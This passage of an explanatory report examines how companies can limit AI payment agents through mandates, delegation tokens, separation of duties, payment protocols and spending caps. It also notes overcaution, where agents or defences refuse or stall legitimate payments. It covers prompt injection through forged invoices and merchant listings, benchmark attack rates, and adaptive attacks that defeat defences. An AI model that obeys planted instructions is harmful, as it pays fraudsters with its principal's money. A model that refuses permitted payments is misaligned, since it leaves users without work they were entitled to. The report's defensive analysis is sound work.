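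The treasurer may also authorise something that a connection can't do, such as a payment in Polish złoty when Bank B's connection handles only euros and sterling. The payment fails, and an agent trying to clear an invoice may then find another route, such as paying the supplier directly from the broker account, which the treasurer never considered when she gave the agent access to the broker.

### A mandate for supplier payments

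A usable mandate covers the action, resource, purpose, counterparty, expiry and method of revocation, meaning withdrawal before it expires. The treasurer might sign this one on a Monday:

| Part | Content | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | From the company to the treasury agent, all four copies | Bank B |
| Action | Create payments, but not change supplier records | Bank B for payments, the ledger for records |
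| Resource | The euro account at Bank B | Bank B |
| Purpose | Settle invoices that match an order and a delivery | The company |
| Counterparty | Account numbers on the supplier list that the finance director signed | Bank B, if it holds the list |
| Limits | €10,000 a payment and €200,000 a week | Bank B |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Bank B |
| Revocation | The treasurer or finance director, on Bank B's website | Bank B, before each payment |
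| Delegation | A helper may receive part of this authority but may not pass it on | Bank B, if the helper's token shows the chain |

The purpose matters most to the company, but Bank B can't check it. A payment of €2,300 to the German supplier satisfies every other row even if the supplier never sent an invoice. The company can turn the purpose into a condition by requiring each payment to carry a signed statement from the ledger that the invoice matches an order and a delivery. The statement proves little if the agent wrote all three entries itself, so someone other than the agent has to record the delivery.

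The mandate identifies suppliers by account number because two of them may have nearly identical names. The agent must not be able to edit the supplier list, because it could then add any account and the counterparty row would no longer restrict whom it pays.

A mandate expires without any further message, but a revocation has to reach every system that accepts the mandate. If Bank B checked for withdrawn mandates only once an hour, the agent could take about 60 more actions after the treasurer revoked its authority, totalling £120,000 if all of them were average payments. A shorter mandate reduces that risk but has to be renewed more often, and a treasurer who signs the same page every week will eventually stop reading it.

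### Passing authority to a helper

When the treasury agent starts a helper to pay the German invoice, it also decides how much of its authority to hand over. The helper should be allowed only actions that its parent may take (the set P) and that its task requires (the set T), so its own set of permitted actions H must satisfy H ⊆ P ∩ T. If the helper starts a second helper whose task requires the set of actions U, the second helper can hold at most P ∩ T ∩ U, so authority can shrink at each step but never grow.

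The parent agent in this example is allowed to pay 300 suppliers until Friday. The task needs one payment of €2,300 to one account this morning, so the helper should receive authority for only that payment. If the task also required selling dollars, which the parent is not allowed to do, the parent could not pass that permission on. The agent should then ask the treasurer for more authority rather than borrow the permission from another agent that has it.

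The rule works well for yes-or-no permissions but not for totals. The parent may spend €200,000 a week, and it could start three helpers and allow each to spend "up to €200,000 this week". No helper would have more authority than the parent, but together they could spend €600,000. The parent has to divide the total among them, or Bank B has to count all their payments against the one mandate.

### Tokens that can only narrow

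Software can enforce part of this rule. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that its holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, or caveats, and the service accepts a request only if the request meets all of them.

The design relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short fingerprint. Nobody can produce the fingerprint without the key, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the key. For the German invoice, the token could develop like this:

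1. Bank B keeps a secret key K. It gives the token a random number n and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n).
2. It adds the caveat c₁, "create payments from the euro account until Friday, 18:00", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). Copy 3 receives n, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀.
3. Copy 3 adds c₂, "only to the German supplier's account, and at most €2,300", and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It gives the helper n, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁.
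4. The helper presents the token with its payment. Bank B starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. It then checks the payment against both caveats.

The helper would need s₁ to remove c₂, and it cannot recover s₁ from s₂. It could add the caveat "at most €23,000", but the €2,300 limit would still apply because all the caveats have to hold.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. Bank B could refuse a payment unless the company's invoice-matching service confirms it, which would partly enforce the purpose row of the mandate. Revocation can work the same way, with a service confirming that the treasurer hasn't withdrawn the mandate. Alternatively, Bank B can issue tokens that last only seconds. Birgisson and colleagues consider macaroons quick enough to compute for that.

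Macaroons have considerable drawbacks. Only the service that holds K can verify a macaroon, so the broker cannot check one from Bank B, and the treasury agent needs a separate token for each system. A thief can use a stolen macaroon for anything its caveats allow, unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or key. Birgisson and colleagues concede that their design's only real advantages over older systems with public-key certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid them.

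Macaroons enforce the part of the delegation rule that limits a helper to its parent's authority, but not the part that limits it to what its task needs. A badly designed or manipulated parent can pass on its token unchanged. Bank B could reject any helper's token that doesn't specify one payee and one amount. The company could also have an ordinary program, rather than the language model, derive the helper's token from the approved invoice.

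Anyone who collects several macaroons holds all their permissions at once. A helper that updates supplier records in the morning and prepares payments in the afternoon could hold both permissions by the end of the day.

### Ordinary permissions that permit theft together

Someone has to update account details when suppliers change banks, and someone has to release payments. A person who can do both can replace the German supplier's account number with a friend's, pay the next invoice and then restore the old number. The ledger will show a paid invoice, and Bank B's records will show a payment to the account that was on file that day. The company may not suspect anything until the supplier asks for its money.

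An agent with both permissions can cause the same loss without a motive if it acts on a forged letter about a change of bank.

Some combinations of permissions are harder to spot because one of them looks passive. The treasury agent reads the company's mailbox. If Bank B sends its one-time approval codes to that mailbox, the agent can approve its own payments, even though its email access is "read only" in every list of its permissions.

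### Separation of duties

Bookkeepers have long divided such tasks between people. Clark and Wilson (1987) brought the practice into computer security theory in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security at the time focused on keeping information secret, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about integrity, meaning that their records stay correct and their assets stay where they should.

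Their model lets staff change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent, such as a program that always enters both sides of a bookkeeping entry. It also requires different people to carry out different parts of a process. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. One person with all four jobs could order from an invented supplier and pay for goods that never arrive. The computer keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and somebody must certify that the list gives nobody a dangerous combination of permissions.

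Banks use a simpler version, the maker-checker rule, in which one person enters a transaction and another releases it. A static rule might allow Anna only ever to enter payments, while a dynamic rule might also let her release payments that Ben entered, but not her own. Nash and Poland gave an example of a dynamic policy that the US government's computer security criteria of the time could not enforce on their own, although businesses used such policies and software could apply them efficiently.

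For the treasury agent, a useful dynamic rule is that whoever changed an account number may not release a payment to it. The rule must still apply after the agent loses permission to edit supplier records. Suppose the agent could edit those records only in January and could release payments only from March. It never held both permissions at once, but an account number it changed in January is still in the ledger. The program that enforces the rule therefore needs the history of changes as well as the current list of permissions.

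Separation of duties also assumes that the two parties fail independently. If a maker misses 2% of forged account changes and an independent checker also misses 2%, both will miss one in 2,500. If the maker and checker are copies of the same agent, and every forgery that fools one fools the other, both will miss one in 50. A checker that uses a different model should do better. A clerk who phones the supplier on a number from the original contract should do better still, because she relies on evidence the forger did not supply.

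### Why no administrator sees the combination

The ledger's administrator sees a program that edits supplier records, and Bank B's administrator sees a program that creates payments. Both arrangements are normal, and neither administrator has any reason to know about the other's. If one system held both the records and the payments, its administrator could notice that the agent had both permissions.

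This is the usual situation for an agent in linked systems. If the treasury agent has three permissions in each of four systems, its 12 permissions form 66 pairs. Only 12 of those pairs lie within one system, so no single administrator can see both permissions in the other 54. Adding a second broker with three more permissions would create 39 new pairs. Most would be harmless, but someone has to check them to find any that aren't.

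Only the company can do so. It needs one list of everything the agent may do in every system and another of the combinations the company forbids, and it should compare the two whenever either changes. In this example, the company should stop the agent from editing bank details but let it keep creating payments. If Bank B also holds its own copy of the approved account numbers, a false ledger entry alone cannot redirect a payment.

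### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Most of these controls need custom work between a company and its banks. Payment firms are trying to standardise signed mandates for online shopping, where the merchant may never have dealt with the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most fully documented attempt. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 April. The FIDO Alliance reports that version 0.2, which Google released alongside the donation, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

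AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent pays, and the firms that handle the payment check it. Either can be open, setting conditions that a future purchase must meet, or closed, giving the details of one purchase.

The treasury agent could use AP2 to buy software. The treasurer wants a one-year licence for a forecasting tool, from either of two resellers, for no more than £900. She won't be at her desk when the agent finds one.

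1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, with the acceptable product and the two resellers, and an open Payment Mandate, with the price limit and the company's card. Both include the agent's public key and an expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface", which is an approval screen that contains no language model, displays the conditions. The treasurer confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
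3. The agent finds the licence for £850. The reseller signs a record of the product and price.
4. The agent fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a fingerprint of the reseller's record, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
5. The firm that holds the company's card details compares the open and closed Payment Mandates. If the purchase meets the conditions, it releases a payment token for that purchase.
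6. The reseller compares the Checkout Mandates with the order. Its payment processor checks the token and takes the money.
7. The reseller and the processor return signed receipts.

If the treasurer stayed at her desk, she could approve the £850 purchase herself, and the open mandates would be unnecessary.

Several details of AP2 closely follow least privilege. It recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs, so the chosen reseller does not learn who its competitor was. If a reseller's software encounters a condition it does not recognise, it must treat the condition as failed. It can then request the treasurer's direct approval.

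AP2 is also inconsistent about units of money, which suggests that the standard is still young. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of pence or cents, but one of its own examples gives the maximum as 100.50 dollars. A programmer who followed the example and wrote 900 for £900 would set a limit of £9. The opposite mistake would be worse. If a limit of 90,000 pence were read as pounds, it would allow a purchase of £90,000 instead of £900.

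### What the signatures leave unproved

If every check passes, the records show that someone with control of the approval system accepted the conditions, that the agent's key signed this purchase, and that the purchase met the conditions. The reseller can't claim later that the order was for something else, because it signed the product and price.

It is less certain that the treasurer herself approved. AP2 allows a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank's wallet app, to sign for her. It also allows the firm that provides the agent to collect her consent and sign with its own key. In the second case, the reseller must trust the firm's claim that she consented. One company may fill every role in the protocol, and then the supposedly independent records all come from the same source.

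The records also don't show that the conditions were what she wanted. The agent drafts them, and if it lists the basic edition when she needed the professional one, her signature authorizes the wrong product. Under AP2, the agent should repeat back what it understood, so she can catch the mistake if she reads that summary.

The protection against buying twice has a similar weakness. Under AP2, an agent must wait for a signed rejection before it uses an open mandate for another purchase, and this rule should be enforced in a part of the agent that the language model cannot control. Card firms may reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to. For repeated purchases, the treasurer can set a total budget, but this works only if someone keeps a running total of what the agent spends. If the mandate allowed two cards from different providers, the providers would have to share that total,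 and AP2 does not describe how.

AP2 covers revocation in even less detail. It says the agent's provider should let users manage their active mandates, but it defines no way for a reseller or card firm to learn that the treasurer has withdrawn one. Implementers could add a status check to the signed format. Transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another is also outside AP2's scope, so it provides no standard solution to the delegation problem.

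Little of the treasury agent's daily work would fit AP2. The current version supports payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments, while real-time bank transfers are still on the roadmap. Adoption also appears to be small. Lumar's *AP2*, a page by a website-analysis vendor, rated it as "early pilots" in July 2026.

### Card-network agent tokens

For years, Visa and Mastercard have replaced card numbers with substitute numbers that work only on a particular phone or at a particular merchant. In 2025, both introduced versions for AI agents. The network links the substitute number to a registered agent and can restrict where and how the agent uses it. The bank that issued the card can see that an agent made the purchase, and a thief who copies the number can't use it elsewhere.

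An agent token shows that the network connected this card to this agent and that the charge met the network's restrictions, but it does not by itself show what the cardholder asked for. If the agent buys the wrong edition from the right reseller at an acceptable price, the treasurer can't detect the mistake from the token but might be able to from an AP2 Checkout Mandate.

The two can work together, because the firm that holds the card details may send the Payment Mandate to the network and receive a token for that one purchase. Mastercard also has Verifiable Intent, a system for recording a user's instructions. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard developed it with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is turning these contributions into common specifications.

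### The consent gap in payments law

A technically sound mandate may still not satisfy payments law. In late 2026, the law in both Britain and the EU is based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which Britain copied into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept after Brexit.

Consent is the easier requirement to meet. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, but she can consent to a series of payments in advance, in whatever form she and her bank have agreed. A signed mandate could count as consent if her contract with the bank recognises it.

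Authentication rules are stricter. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the bank must normally use strong customer authentication, which requires two independent factors from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank must also tie the check to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. A mandate for "up to £900 from either of two resellers" has no specific amount or payee. The agent later signs the final figures with its own key, but that signature does not authenticate the customer.

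Open banking, which lets authorised firms read customers' accounts and start payments for them, has the same limitation. A customer can give a firm lasting permission to read her account, although British firms ask her to reconfirm it every 90 days and EU banks usually authenticate her again every 180 days. But she has to approve each ordinary one-off payment with her bank, so an agent that relies on open banking could read her account for months without being able to make such a payment on its own.

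The exceptions to this check fit agents unevenly. A bank can skip it for payees on the customer's trusted list, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, which suits regular bills such as rent better than shopping. Card payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement also need no new check, but an agent that shops around acts for the buyer, not the merchant. Britain's variable recurring payments come closer to a mandate. The customer authenticates once and sets maximum amounts, and an authorised firm can then make payments within them. Britain's competition authority required the nine largest current-account banks to support these for transfers between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has been working to extend them to other payments, such as household bills.

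The treasury agent is in a stronger position than a consumer's agent, because the rules exempt secure payment systems that only businesses can use, if the regulator is satisfied that they are at least as safe. Large companies already send files of payments to their banks this way, and Bank B could connect the agent through such a system. But a larger business can agree to waive some legal protections, including the rule that a bank's record of a payment does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised it. The treasurer should check for that waiver before giving an agent the company's credentials.

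The gap matters more for consumers as demand grows, and Mills found that one in five British adults were already open to AI making decisions for them. The FCA's planned framework for agentic finance has not yet led to new payment rules. The British government said in 2024 that it intended to move the authentication requirements into the FCA's rulebook, where the regulator could make them less prescriptive. The FCA could then accept advance mandates, but it would still have to decide what evidence of consent a bank needs.

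EU legislators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Its transition period is long, so the 2015 directive still applies in late 2026. For now, when a bank in the EU or the UK receives a payment instruction from a consumer's agent, the customer must approve that payment unless an exemption covers it.

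## Manipulated instructions: when an authorised agent does what nobody authorised

On another Monday, the German supplier's invoice for €2,300 arrives with an extra line giving a new bank account for all future payments. A fraudster who broke into the supplier's mailbox added the line. The treasury agent reads the invoice, puts the new account number into the payment and sends the money.

The agent passes the identity checks, as any genuine agent would even if someone had manipulated it, and its permission covers the payment. The invoice matches a real order and a real delivery. If Bank B holds the signed list of supplier accounts, it rejects the payment. If the treasurer never set up that list, every check passes and the fraudster receives €2,300.

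This is a prompt injection, because the agent treats text planted in a document as an instruction. Clerks have long fallen for forged changes of bank details, but an attacker can also ask an agent for things that would make a clerk suspicious, such as skipping a check or forwarding other suppliers' invoices. Wording that works on one company's agent may well work on the agents of every other company that bought the same product.

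### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, was allowed to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The compiler's own permission covered that file, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

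Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it worked for two parties, held some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two kinds of authority separate. The treasury agent is in a similar position. The fraudster has no authority over the company's euro account, but he can supply an account number, and the agent uses the company's authority to pay it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. If users had been able to give the compiler only capabilities instead of file names, they could not have pointed it at the billing file. For payments, Bank B could issue a reference for each approved supplier and accept only those references from the agent. The agent could not then pay an account number it found in an invoice, because it would have no way to turn the number into a reference.

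### Instructions and data in one stream

Tymshare's programmers could at least find the line of code that wrote the debugging output, but an agent has no such line because its language model receives the software supplier's instructions, the treasurer's request, the invoice and the bank's replies as one long sequence of text. Developers can put markers around the invoice and train the model not to follow any instructions inside them, but this only reduces the chance that it will. Database software solved a similar problem by letting programmers send a command and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

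The agent can't ignore everything in an invoice. It needs the amount and the due date, and if the supplier offers to take half the money now and half in March, the company wants the agent to consider the offer. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the information an agent needs to finish a task arrives through the same channels an attacker can use.

### Tests on banking tasks

Most current tests descend from *AgentDojo* (2024), which includes a simulated bank account with 11 tools. The banking tests pair each of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, with each of 9 attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, for a total of 144 combinations. The two main results are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

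Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran the banking tasks twice with a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B. Without a defence, 46.5% of the 288 attacks succeeded. The agent completed 79.2% of its tasks when it was not attacked and 64.9% under attack.

Other models do much better, but a low attack rate can be misleading, because an agent that makes no payments is also safe from this fraud. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions. However, the model had often put off financial actions when the request left something unclear, so the experimenters rewrote its instructions to make it act without asking. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticises defences that lower attack success by refusing broadly.

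*FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against fraudsters who adapt during a conversation. Four agents each withstood six to eight of its nine prompt-injection tasks. These preliminary results come from one attempt per task. The tasks had no matching legitimate requests, so an agent that refused everything would have scored nine.

*PROVISO* (2026) records a case closer to the forged invoice. A user asked for one extra payment to a music service after a price rise. The description of an earlier transaction contained text directing the agent to change the recipient of a scheduled payment, and the agent proposed the change. A second model screening the agent's actions allowed it. On a real account, the change would have sent every later payment on that schedule to the wrong recipient.

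### Tests on signed purchases

Signed mandates do not prevent this manipulation, because the agent reads the merchant's text before anyone signs. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on AP2, Google's protocol for signed mandates, and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without the instructions. The signatures remained valid both in this attack and in a different one, where the user tried to talk the agent into revealing other customers' data and succeeded in 2 of 10 trials.

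Ten trials of one task with one model is a small experiment. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger one on AP2's version 0.2, using the small Gemini models that its sample agents specify. They put text in merchants' listings and measured three kinds of harm:

- The agent looked up another customer's payment details in 45 of 50 trials.
- The agent put something in the signed cart that the merchant had not displayed, such as a changed price or an extra item, in 28 of 50.
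- The agent recommended the more expensive of two suitable products in 66 of 90, after reading a false claim about stock or about which product had replaced which.

Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds. The success rate of the payment-details attack rose from 32% to 60% and then 90% on the same model. A firm that had stopped testing after the first round would have greatly underestimated its risk.

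The protocol's limits help when somebody fills them in, but the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty. When Louck and colleagues applied a list of allowed payees to 634 carts with a redirected payment, it rejected all of them. But no check on the signed records caught the false claims about stock, because the cart contained a real product at its displayed price and the records showed no inconsistency.

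Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to the same version in *Beyond the Mandate* and rated 8 as high risk. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own. All of this evidence therefore comes from sample code and test systems. AP2's own designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" in their security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, and rely on limits to contain the damage.

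### Separating the planner from the reader

If the model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart, the software around it can. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Based on the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle the forged invoice like this:

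1. The planning model reads only the treasurer's request to pay the day's invoices. It writes a short program that opens each invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and creates a payment.
2. The interpreter runs this program and makes all the calls to the mailbox and the bank.
3. When the program needs a value from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return the value.
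4. The interpreter attaches a tag to the value that records where it came from.
5. Before it creates the payment, the interpreter applies the company's rules to the values and their tags. One rule might be that an account number must never come from an email.

The fraudster's line can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. It can still change the account number that the reading model returns, and the tags and rules are meant to catch that change. The idea goes back to work on Hardy's problem. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this definition to information-flow integrity, the principle that untrusted data should not influence trusted actions.

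Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. One of their sample rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that rule the treasury agent could not pay any invoices, since it reads every amount from an invoice. To pay them, the company would have to take the amount from the order in its ledger, assuming an employee entered it there, and use the invoice only to confirm it.

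Ma and colleagues' system, ROPE, sets separate rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request, but none of the documents, and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. Ordinary code then checks that the exact account number appears in one of those sources. The treasurer could allow the supplier's authenticated email address as a source for delivery dates, but she should not allow it for account numbers, because the fraudster in this example is writing from the supplier's real mailbox and would pass the authentication.

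This protection is harder to add to an existing agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor outside the model receives the finished payment instruction but not the reasoning behind it. The monitor therefore can't directly detect whether the model took the account number from the supplier list or from the invoice. Comparing the number with a trusted list avoids this problem, but works only for values that a list can contain.

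### The cost in unfinished tasks

These defences also block legitimate work. The table shows how many ordinary tasks agents completed in recent tests when nobody was attacking them, and how many attacks still succeeded with the defence on. The data-flow results come from *SPA* (2026), and the CaMeL results from reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

| Defence | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Source |
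|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, fixed rules compiled from a written policy | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Progent, rules that a model writes for each task | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 62.5% | 5.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| CaMeL's rules, with planner and reader separate in both cases | AgentDojo banking | 67–71% | 37.5% | 0% | *The LLMbda Calculus* |
| SPA's data-flow rules, with planning first in both cases | AgentDojo, all areas | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0% | *SPA* |
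| ROPE | AgentDyn | 46.7% | 36.7% | 0.3% | Ma and colleagues |

The rows use different models, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Several figures come from people testing their own product, and the banking test has only 16 ordinary tasks. The loss of 8.3 percentage points reported by Yu and colleagues is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In AgentDyn, a newer test, the agent has to discover more of the task as it works. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) attributes this to CaMeL's difficulty with work that goes beyond the initial request. A treasury agent that receives an unexpected offer from a supplier would have the same difficulty.

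In one test, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the company's account number appeared only in the bill. Nobody had tampered with the bill, but an attacker's account number would have come from the same document, so a check on origin could not distinguish the two. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked something, 83 were of this type. NOMOS also refused to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

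With CaMeL's rules switched off, separating the planner from the reader still stopped all but 5 of the 622 attacks that the experimenters scored. This is probably because most of the attackers in the test want an extra payment, and the planning model never receives that request. Switching the rules on stopped the remaining 5 but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. A treasurer still needs the rules, because the fraudster she faces changes the account number on a payment she requested instead of asking for an extra one.

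Some of the lost work can be recovered. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent whose planner may decide, before it reads anything untrusted, to accept particular values from untrusted sources. The agent completed up to 75% of the banking tasks, compared with CaMeL's 37.5%, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. But a planner that agrees in advance to accept an account number from an invoice is again open to manipulation through that invoice. Another option is to ask a person whenever a rule blocks an action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked the origin of data needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than a basic agent and completed as many tasks. According to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), redesigning the system helps only up to a point. The paper leaves the question of when software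 may safely relax a restriction to future work.

### Confirming a new account by phone

Suppliers rarely change banks, so a company can avoid much of this drawback for supplier payments by keeping a list of supplier accounts that the agent cannot edit. The agent then never needs to take an account number from an invoice. It can also pay the electricity bill once somebody has confirmed the account and added it to the list.

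The confirmation has to use a channel the fraudster does not control. When the account number on an invoice differs from the one on the list, the software holds the payment. A clerk then phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, asks for the new details and enters them, and a colleague approves the change. Replying to the email is useless, since the fraudster may answer it. The clerk should also avoid any phone number the agent has looked up, as it may come from the same forged invoice.

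If each of the 300 approved suppliers changes banks once every five years, the company has 60 changes a year to confirm by phone. At 20 minutes each, the calls take 20 hours a year. Delay is the bigger problem, since a supplier who can't be reached on Friday will be paid late. The fraud often includes an urgent request to skip the call, so the treasurer should decide in advance that nobody may skip it.

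### Whether training can solve the problem

Some of this machinery would be unnecessary if models learned to recognise manipulation. People also receive instructions and data together, but an experienced clerk knows that an invoice has no authority over her. Models have improved at this. Yu and colleagues cite a success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo for attacks against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to reject injected instructions. When Louck and colleagues tried their false claims about stock on Claude Opus 5, it recommended the more expensive product in only 1.2% of trials and often proposed checking the claim with the merchant.

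Training can also address attacks that rules about an instruction's origin miss. Ma and colleagues found 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 44 of them, the harm was in the content the agent wrote, such as a dangerous link in a message to the right colleague. A defence would have to interpret the message to catch this kind of harm.

One reason not to rely on training alone is that some attacks still succeed. If each forged invoice had an independent 1.2% chance of being paid, a fraudster would need to email 58 of them, at almost no cost, to have an even chance of at least one payment.

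A buyer also has trouble finding out which models are resistant. Louck and colleagues tested the same false claims on 17 Google models and found that the claims succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. The more capable models were no safer. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 when it read the claim on a web page. The premium version identified the text as an attack in one trial and followed it in 11 of the other 12. Even if a treasurer finds a resistant model, the next update may make it less resistant.

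The most serious objection is that developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but now exceeded 90% for most of them. For two defences that rely on prompting, by marking or repeating the trusted text, the rate rose from about 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95%. The 12 included Meta SecAlign and another defence based on training, and Nasr and colleagues considered none of them robust.

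They gave themselves plenty of computing power and many attempts, which a fraudster targeting one company may not have. However, the fraudster could buy the same treasury agent and practise on that copy until an attack works.

Adaptive attacks are also a problem for some defences outside the model. Ma and colleagues let a program rewrite its attacks against several of them. On one model, the success rate against DRIFT, which judges whether each action fits the user's request, rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Louck and colleagues used other models to rewrite forged cart instructions, and 79% of the rewritten instructions got past the researchers' own text scanner. Rewriting made almost no difference against ROPE, because it checks where an account number came from, which does not depend on how persuasive the invoice is. This is a good reason to check the payee in this way and to treat the model's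 training as an additional protection, especially for choices that cannot be checked against a list.

### Payments to the wrong approved supplier

Even with a perfect list of payees, an agent can still pay the wrong one. In 8 of the 288 attacks on Yu and colleagues' defended agent, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before instead of to the attacker. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. The written policy allowed these payments, so the defence did not block them, and the test did not count them as successful attacks.

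An outside fraudster gains nothing from such a payment, but a dishonest supplier on the list could. It might add text to its invoice that leads the agent to pay twice, or to pay for goods that never arrived. Phoning the supplier would only confirm that the account is correct. The company can guard against both by requiring the ledger's signed statement that the invoice matches an order and a delivery, and by allowing only one payment for each statement. Where nobody records a delivery, as with many services, a cap on what each supplier can receive at least limits the loss.

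## Operating parameters: limits on amount, speed and sequence

Operating parameters limit the amount, speed, timing, counterparty or sequence of actions that an agent has permission to take. For example, if the treasury agent has permission to pay suppliers, an operating parameter can cap how much each supplier receives.

Bank B can usually check a permission by looking at the request alone, but checking most operating parameters also requires a record of the agent's earlier actions. A £2,000 payment may be acceptable at 10:14 but exceed the hourly cap at 10:15, so the software that applies the cap has to track what the agent has already spent. This is harder when four copies of the agent are spending from several accounts.

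### Why the limit cannot be in the prompt

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it had, which it put at about $250,000. According to Finder's *What happens to your money*, an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and instructed it to "make no mistakes". A wallet that blocked transfers above $100 would have prevented the loss.

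A limit written into the treasury agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than £50,000 an hour", depends on the agent's cooperation, just as "pay only approved suppliers" does. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the resources that agents use, classes this as soft enforcement for that reason. Even a cooperative agent may add up its payments wrongly, and each copy of the agent has no record of what the other copies have spent. Telling the agent its limits is still useful because it can then plan within them.

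Hard enforcement uses separate software to stop the agent at its limit, whatever the agent does. In *Agent Contracts*, this software checks the total after each action, because nobody knows exactly what a call to a language model will cost until it finishes. Payments need a check before they are sent, because otherwise an agent that had spent £49,000 of a £50,000 limit could still send one more payment of any size.

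The company can run this check in a gateway, a program between the agent and the banks. The gateway holds the credentials for the bank accounts, and the agent can only send it payment requests. If the agent also had its own credential for Bank B, it could bypass the gateway. The agent also must not be able to edit the gateway's settings, so the two can't run under the same administrator account.

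### Types of limit

Each type of limit stops some failures and misses others:

| Limit | Example for the treasury agent | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action cap | €10,000 a payment | A debt of €2,300 misread as €23,000 | Many smaller payments |
| Cumulative cap | £50,000 an hour | A run of wrong payments | A slow loss over several weeks |
| Rate limit | 5 payments a minute | A program stuck in a loop | One large payment |
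| Approved counterparties | 300 supplier accounts | A fraudster's account on a forged invoice | Paying an approved supplier twice |
| Time window | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | Payments while nobody is on duty | Errors during office hours |
| Price band | Within 1% of the market exchange rate | Converting currency at a bad rate | An unnecessary conversion at a good rate |
| Exposure limit | £100,000 in euros beyond what the company owes | A large currency position built from small trades | A payment to the wrong supplier |
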